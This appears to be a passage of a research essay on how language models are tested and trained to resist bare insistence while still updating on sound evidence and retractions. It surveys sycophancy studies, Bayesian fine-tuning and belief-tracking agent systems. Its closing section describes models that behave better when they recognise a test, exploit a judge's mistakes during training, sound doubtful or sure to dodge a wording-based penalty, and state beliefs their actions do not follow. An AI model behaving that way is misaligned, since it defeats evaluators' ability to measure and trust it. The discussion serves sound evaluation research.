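| What the copies hear | Credence the evidence supports | Stubborn system | Pliable system | Open system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
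| Sound report | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Flawed report | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Insistence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Positive result, then negative | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Negative result, then positive | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Sound report, later withdrawn | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

All three systems blame the factory at first and clear it after the sound report, so a test that only recorded whether the answer changed would score them the same. The other rows show how they differ. The stubborn system updates too little, gives too much weight to whatever it heard first, and hardly moves back when the laboratory withdraws the report, while the pliable system follows whatever it heard last.

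Testers should compare each credence with what the evidence supported, not with who polluted the well. The laboratory test comes back negative for 20% of guilty factories, and a system that lowers its credence in guilt to 0.40 after one of these false negatives has made no error. Shapira and colleagues defend the same standard because a model can't use information it doesn't have. Testers should also run the whole set in reverse, with a system that initially believes the factory is innocent. Otherwise, a system that lowers its credence in guilt regardless of the evidence could look responsive to it.

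The copies also need room to reason before they answer. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model can't finish its reasoning, giving in to pressure and correcting its own mistakes look like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has room to reason, the two become distinct and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A test that allows only one-word replies may therefore make a model look pliable when a longer reply would have shown it was open to persuasion.

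Few arguments come with error rates, so it is hard to calculate how far one should shift an agent's credence. Testers could estimate this from settled cases. If consultants' reports of a certain quality appear in 60% of cases where the factory was innocent and 30% of cases where it was guilty, such a report should halve the odds of guilt, lowering a credence in guilt of 0.70 to 0.54.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures movement on a scale of this kind, in decibans, where an increase of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. After 16 pieces of evidence, Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.4 decibans towards the truth on average, and a version of Qwen3 that doesn't reason before answering had moved 4.4. Those shifts would raise a probability of 50% to about 58% and 73%, respectively. Whether Qwen3's larger shift was more appropriate depends on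 how strong the evidence was.

### What happens with mere insistence and withdrawn evidence

Including messages that only assert an answer can change how a test's other results are interpreted. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) spent three turns trying to talk nine models out of their answers. They argued for a wrong answer when a model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong. Some messages only asserted the answer, while others added a logical argument, evidence, an endorsement or an emotional appeal.

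Bare assertion, with no supporting argument, led the seven open models to abandon 76% of their correct answers. None of the six kinds of appeal led them to abandon more, and the emotional appeals were about ten percentage points less effective. Without the bare assertions for comparison, someone might have concluded that the arguments were what changed the models' answers.

The two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did respond to content. Adding evidence raised the share of wrong answers they corrected from 78% to 86%, but also raised the share of right answers they gave up from 32% to 41%, so it helped false claims about as much as true ones. The models couldn't look up the evidence for the false claims, so they may have been unable to tell that those claims were false. That is a reason to plant flaws that a careful reader can find in the text, such as vials from the wrong village.

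Models can also abandon a correct conclusion when one reason for it is withdrawn, even if another reason still supports it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In some cases, one candidate had both, and the researchers then withdrew the statement that this candidate had priority. The candidate was still the right choice because of its score, but the models chose correctly only 46.7% of the time on average, after getting every one of these cases right before the withdrawal. When the withdrawal should have changed the answer, they were right 93.1% of the time.

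Many of the models seem to have dropped a conclusion when one reason for it was removed. Qwen3-14B chose correctly in every case where the answer should change but in only 17% of cases where it shouldn't, so a test with only the first kind of case would have given it a perfect score. A short chain of thought raised the ten models' average in the harder cases to 74.5%, though some of the chains treated the candidate who had lost priority as no longer eligible.

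### Training models to resist and to accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) is the starting point for much of the later work on training. The researchers had pairs of models discuss questions in branching conversations, then compared replies that led towards the right answer with replies that led away from it. In the better reply, the model sometimes kept its own answer and sometimes accepted its partner's. The researchers balanced these two kinds of example and used them for preference optimization, which trains a model to make the better reply in each pair more likely. Conversations between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were enough to train one with 70 billion.

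Models trained in only one skill, resisting persuasion or accepting corrections, became bad at the other. Models trained in both did best on tests that included both. This balanced training also improved discussions between a strong and a weak model. Before the training, the pair's accuracy depended on which model spoke first. Afterwards the order mattered less, and the strong model more consistently raised the weak one's accuracy to its own level.

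Tan and colleagues extended this approach to longer conversations and to questions about safety. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B only to resist misleading appeals and another to also accept correct ones. The last column of the table shows the share of answers that would be right after three turns if every right answer were followed by a misleading appeal and every wrong answer by a correct one.

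| Questions | Training | Right at first | Gave up right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 37% | 97% | 99% | 63% |
| Knowledge | Resist only | 36% | 7% | 14% | 43% |
| Knowledge | Resist and accept | 38% | 74% | 89% | 66% |
| Safety | None | 72% | 94% | 72% | 24% |
| Safety | Resist only | 90% | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Safety | Resist and accept | 89% | 14% | 70% | 84% |

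After balanced training, the model usually kept its right answers and corrected its wrong ones on safety questions. On knowledge questions, it still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers. One possible reason is that it lacked the knowledge to tell correct appeals from misleading ones, which practice in responding to appeals wouldn't supply.

Training a model only to resist persuasion gave the highest final score on safety questions, which the model already answered correctly 90% of the time, but it made the remaining mistakes almost impossible to correct.

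Other attempts at balance have also had mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep right answers under pressure. In fact-checking, the trained model gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often, but when given a reference note, it also corrected its wrong answers 54 points less often. When they trained four models on both skills together, one skill still got worse in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

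### Why balance is not enough

*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) offers an explanation for this trade-off. Training for balance usually rewards a model for resisting bare pressure and for updating on testimony that comes with reasons. These rewards don't depend on whether the source is reliable, so the training can make the model more or less deferential but can't teach it which sources to believe.

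They tested this by varying how much weight Qwen2.5-7B's training gave to updating. The uninformative source in the last column is right half the time on questions with two possible answers.

| Training | Held against bare pressure | Switched for a reliable source | Held against an uninformative source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| No weight on updating | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Moderate weight on updating | 56% | 54% | 30% |
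| Heavy weight on updating | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Examples that state the source's reliability | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The untrained model could partly tell the two sources apart, and changing the weight on updating destroyed that ability. For the last row, Yang and Yeung used examples in which the source says how often it is right, and trained the model to switch answers only when that figure was higher than its own confidence. If the source is right 75% of the time, the model should switch when it is 70% confident but not when it is 80% confident.

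Across many combinations of confidence and reliability, the trained model made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. Stating the rule in a prompt raised the untrained model's score to 72%. The trained model was also better at ignoring prestige. When a senior expert with a 50% record disagreed, it kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 44% before training.

However, the model relies on a source's stated reliability even when a separate audit contradicts that figure, so a consultant who falsely claims to be right 95% of the time could still mislead it. The skill was also narrow. It carried over from decimals to percentages (81% of choices were right) but not to phrases such as "3 of 4 comparable cases" (43%).

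Park and colleagues found similarly narrow gains. Training on withdrawn evidence raised accuracy by 32 to 53 points on cases where the answer should stand, when the test used the same kind of problem. When they trained five models only on choosing candidates, accuracy rose by only 2 to 6 points on such cases in other kinds of problem. Testers should therefore keep some formats and subjects out of the training, because a high score on familiar ones may reflect a habit that works only there.

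*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trains a model on the answers an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give. In a task about recommending flights from a few observations, this produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, but training on the true answers did not. Like Sin and colleagues' training on checkable beliefs, the method avoids rewarding lucky guesses but suits only problems where someone can calculate what the evidence supports.

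### Conclusions that an agent can take back

Another way to keep an agent open is to record its reasons for each belief, so that software can find which beliefs to change when a reason fails. The idea comes from artificial intelligence research. In 1977, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman described a circuit-analysis program that recorded which assumptions had led to each result. When it reached a contradiction, it could go back to the assumptions responsible instead of undoing its most recent steps. Jon Doyle presented a general version in 1979 and called it a truth maintenance system.

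Such a system stores each belief with its justifications. Suppose the investigator has two separate reasons to believe that the factory is guilty, the laboratory results and the maintenance log, and has planned a new pipe based on that belief. When the laboratory withdraws its results, the system removes them as a reason and checks whether the belief has another. The log still supports the belief, so the system keeps it, a step that many of Park and colleagues' models missed. If the log then turns out to be forged, the system withdraws the belief and the plan for the pipe. It keeps her measurement of the well's depth, which never depended on who was guilty.

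*DeepRewind* applies this to AI agents that research a question on the web and write a report. Its software builds a graph of sources, evidence, claims, rival hypotheses, plans and draft passages, with links that show what supports, contradicts or depends on what. Unlike a classical truth maintenance system, the software is also meant to stop an agent from accepting risky conclusions.

Before the agent commits to a conclusion, a language model predicts the consequences. The software then scores three costs from 0 to 1: how far the commitment would narrow the remaining hypotheses (κ), how much of the evidence on the claim goes against it (λ), and how much later work the agent would have to redo if the conclusion failed (γ). It also estimates the chance that the agent's future steps would reveal a contradiction (TC). The risk is

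(κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − TC),

and the agent may commit only if this is no more than 0.35.

Suppose the three costs of blaming the factory are 0.80, 0.30 and 0.60, which average 0.57. If the agent's remaining plans have only a 20% chance of revealing a mistake, the risk is 0.45 and the agent has to wait. If it plans to investigate the dry cleaner, which raises that chance to 50%, the risk falls to 0.28 and it may commit. The rule lets an agent settle on an answer for now if it is likely to find out when the answer is wrong.

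If strong contrary evidence later lowers the agent's belief in an accepted claim below 0.5, the software retracts the commitment. It flags or withdraws the plans and draft passages that depended on that claim, and keeps every finding that has independent support.

With GPT-4o as the agent, this reduced premature commitments from 31.7% to 13.1% of all accepted commitments. Across four models and two sets of research tasks, the share of expected insights that appeared in the final report rose by 3.6 percentage points. Most of the reduction in premature commitments came from the check before committing, which on its own brought them down to 14.5%. Retraction on its own left them at 31.2%. This small effect is expected, because a commitment that later fails counts as premature even if the agent retracts it. But retraction did improve the reports. On one set of tasks, retraction alone raised the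 share of expected insights from 16.2% to 17.8%. The check alone raised it to 19.0%, and the two together raised it to 19.6%.

The researchers also planted evidence at the start of some runs. When that evidence contradicted the claim under investigation, the agent with DeepRewind avoided adopting the planted position without independent support in 76% of runs, compared with 38% for the ordinary agent.

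The fall in premature commitments is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study counts a commitment as premature by the same rule that triggers a retraction. If the graph wrongly labels a good source as unreliable, the system won't retract the conclusion and the study won't count it as a failure. An agent that blamed the factory and then searched only for more of its violations could record zero premature commitments. The gain in insights doesn't have this problem, since the tasks come with their own lists of expected insights. A stronger test would use questions with known answers, or have people who can't see the graph judge whether the evidence supported each commitment when the agent made it.

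Graphs like this also depend on a language model to identify which claims support which. In Doyle's system, the reasoning program supplied the justifications explicitly, but an agent has to extract them from ordinary text. If it misses a link, a paragraph that depends on a retracted claim can stay in the report. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) ties an agent's memories to their justifications, but the model that extracts the justifications processes only part of the stored memory at a time, so it could miss a distant link.

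A retracted claim should stay on file. *PACMI* (2026), which describes another memory system of this type, points out that an outdated record is still the right answer to a question about the past. If the council asks why it approved the pipe in March, the agent needs to know what it believed then.

### What could spoil the tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in real work. Tan and colleagues tried to make their checks less obvious by repeating the original question after each message and leaving the check out of the conversation history. This keeps one check from influencing the next, but a model might still recognize the repeated multiple-choice question as a test. Shapira and colleagues varied whether the user would see the answer but mentioned scoring in both versions, so their comparison can't show how models behave when they don't expect a score. The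 best remedy is to use corrections that arise in real work. With the users' permission, a company could find sessions in which a source withdrew a result, replay them up to that point, and compare the model's response with its response to invented cases.

A model's stated beliefs may also differ from its actions. Geng and colleagues found that accumulated context changed some models' tool choices more than their stated views. Testers can check for this by giving the agent a decision that depends on the belief. Suppose a new pipe is worth 100 if the factory is guilty and nothing otherwise, and filters are worth a fixed amount either way. An agent with a credence of 0.70 that wants the best expected result should order the pipe when filters are worth 65 and the filters when they are worth 75. If it says 0.40 after reading the sound report but still orders the pipe when filters are worth 65,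 its decision doesn't reflect its stated change of mind.

Judges can share the errors of the models they assess. In *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 resisted logical fallacies better than GPT-4 and also wrote arguments that a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated as sounder. Perhaps models that reason well are harder to fool, or perhaps Gemini and DeepSeek have similar criteria for what sounds logical. Replacing the judge with ordinary readers only partly helps. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* uses real people's changes of mind as its standard, but people also fall for bad arguments. A safer method is to write a sound report and then change one fact so that the report becomes irrelevant, because testers then know which version is flawed without needing a judge.

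The problem is worse when the same judge also guides the training. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for resisting claims of authority while following the evidence they were given. The same small language model set the rewards and measured the results, by checking whether texts agreed with or contradicted each other. A model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes and appear to improve. On an outside test, one kind of sycophancy fell by up to 17 points, which is better evidence that the training worked.

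Their experiment also shows that training can teach a model merely to sound doubtful. In an early version, the model drifted into short, noncommittal replies, averaging under 60 tokens by step 400. They countered this by first training the model on full answers that followed the evidence, and by limiting how far later training could change it. The rewards also penalized hedging, but the software detects hedging from the wording. A model could avoid the penalty by sounding sure when the evidence is evenly balanced, which would make it less honest about its uncertainty.

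Stengel-Eskin and colleagues likewise warn that a model may acknowledge an argument without taking it into account. A system that answers every objection with "That's a good point, and I'm less certain now" will seem persuadable to anyone who reads only one reply. Testers can avoid this mistake by ignoring the polite phrases and comparing the system's probabilities across the six experiences. If its credence falls to 0.55 whether it receives the sound report, the flawed report or the insistence, its doubt doesn't depend on the arguments.

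Testers can also look inside some models. A model trained on ideal Bayesian answers encoded parts of the Bayesian calculation in its middle layers. Transferring its internal beliefs to a model trained on true answers also transferred part of its advantage. So the beliefs influenced the choice of flight, which is hard to establish from the model's replies alone.
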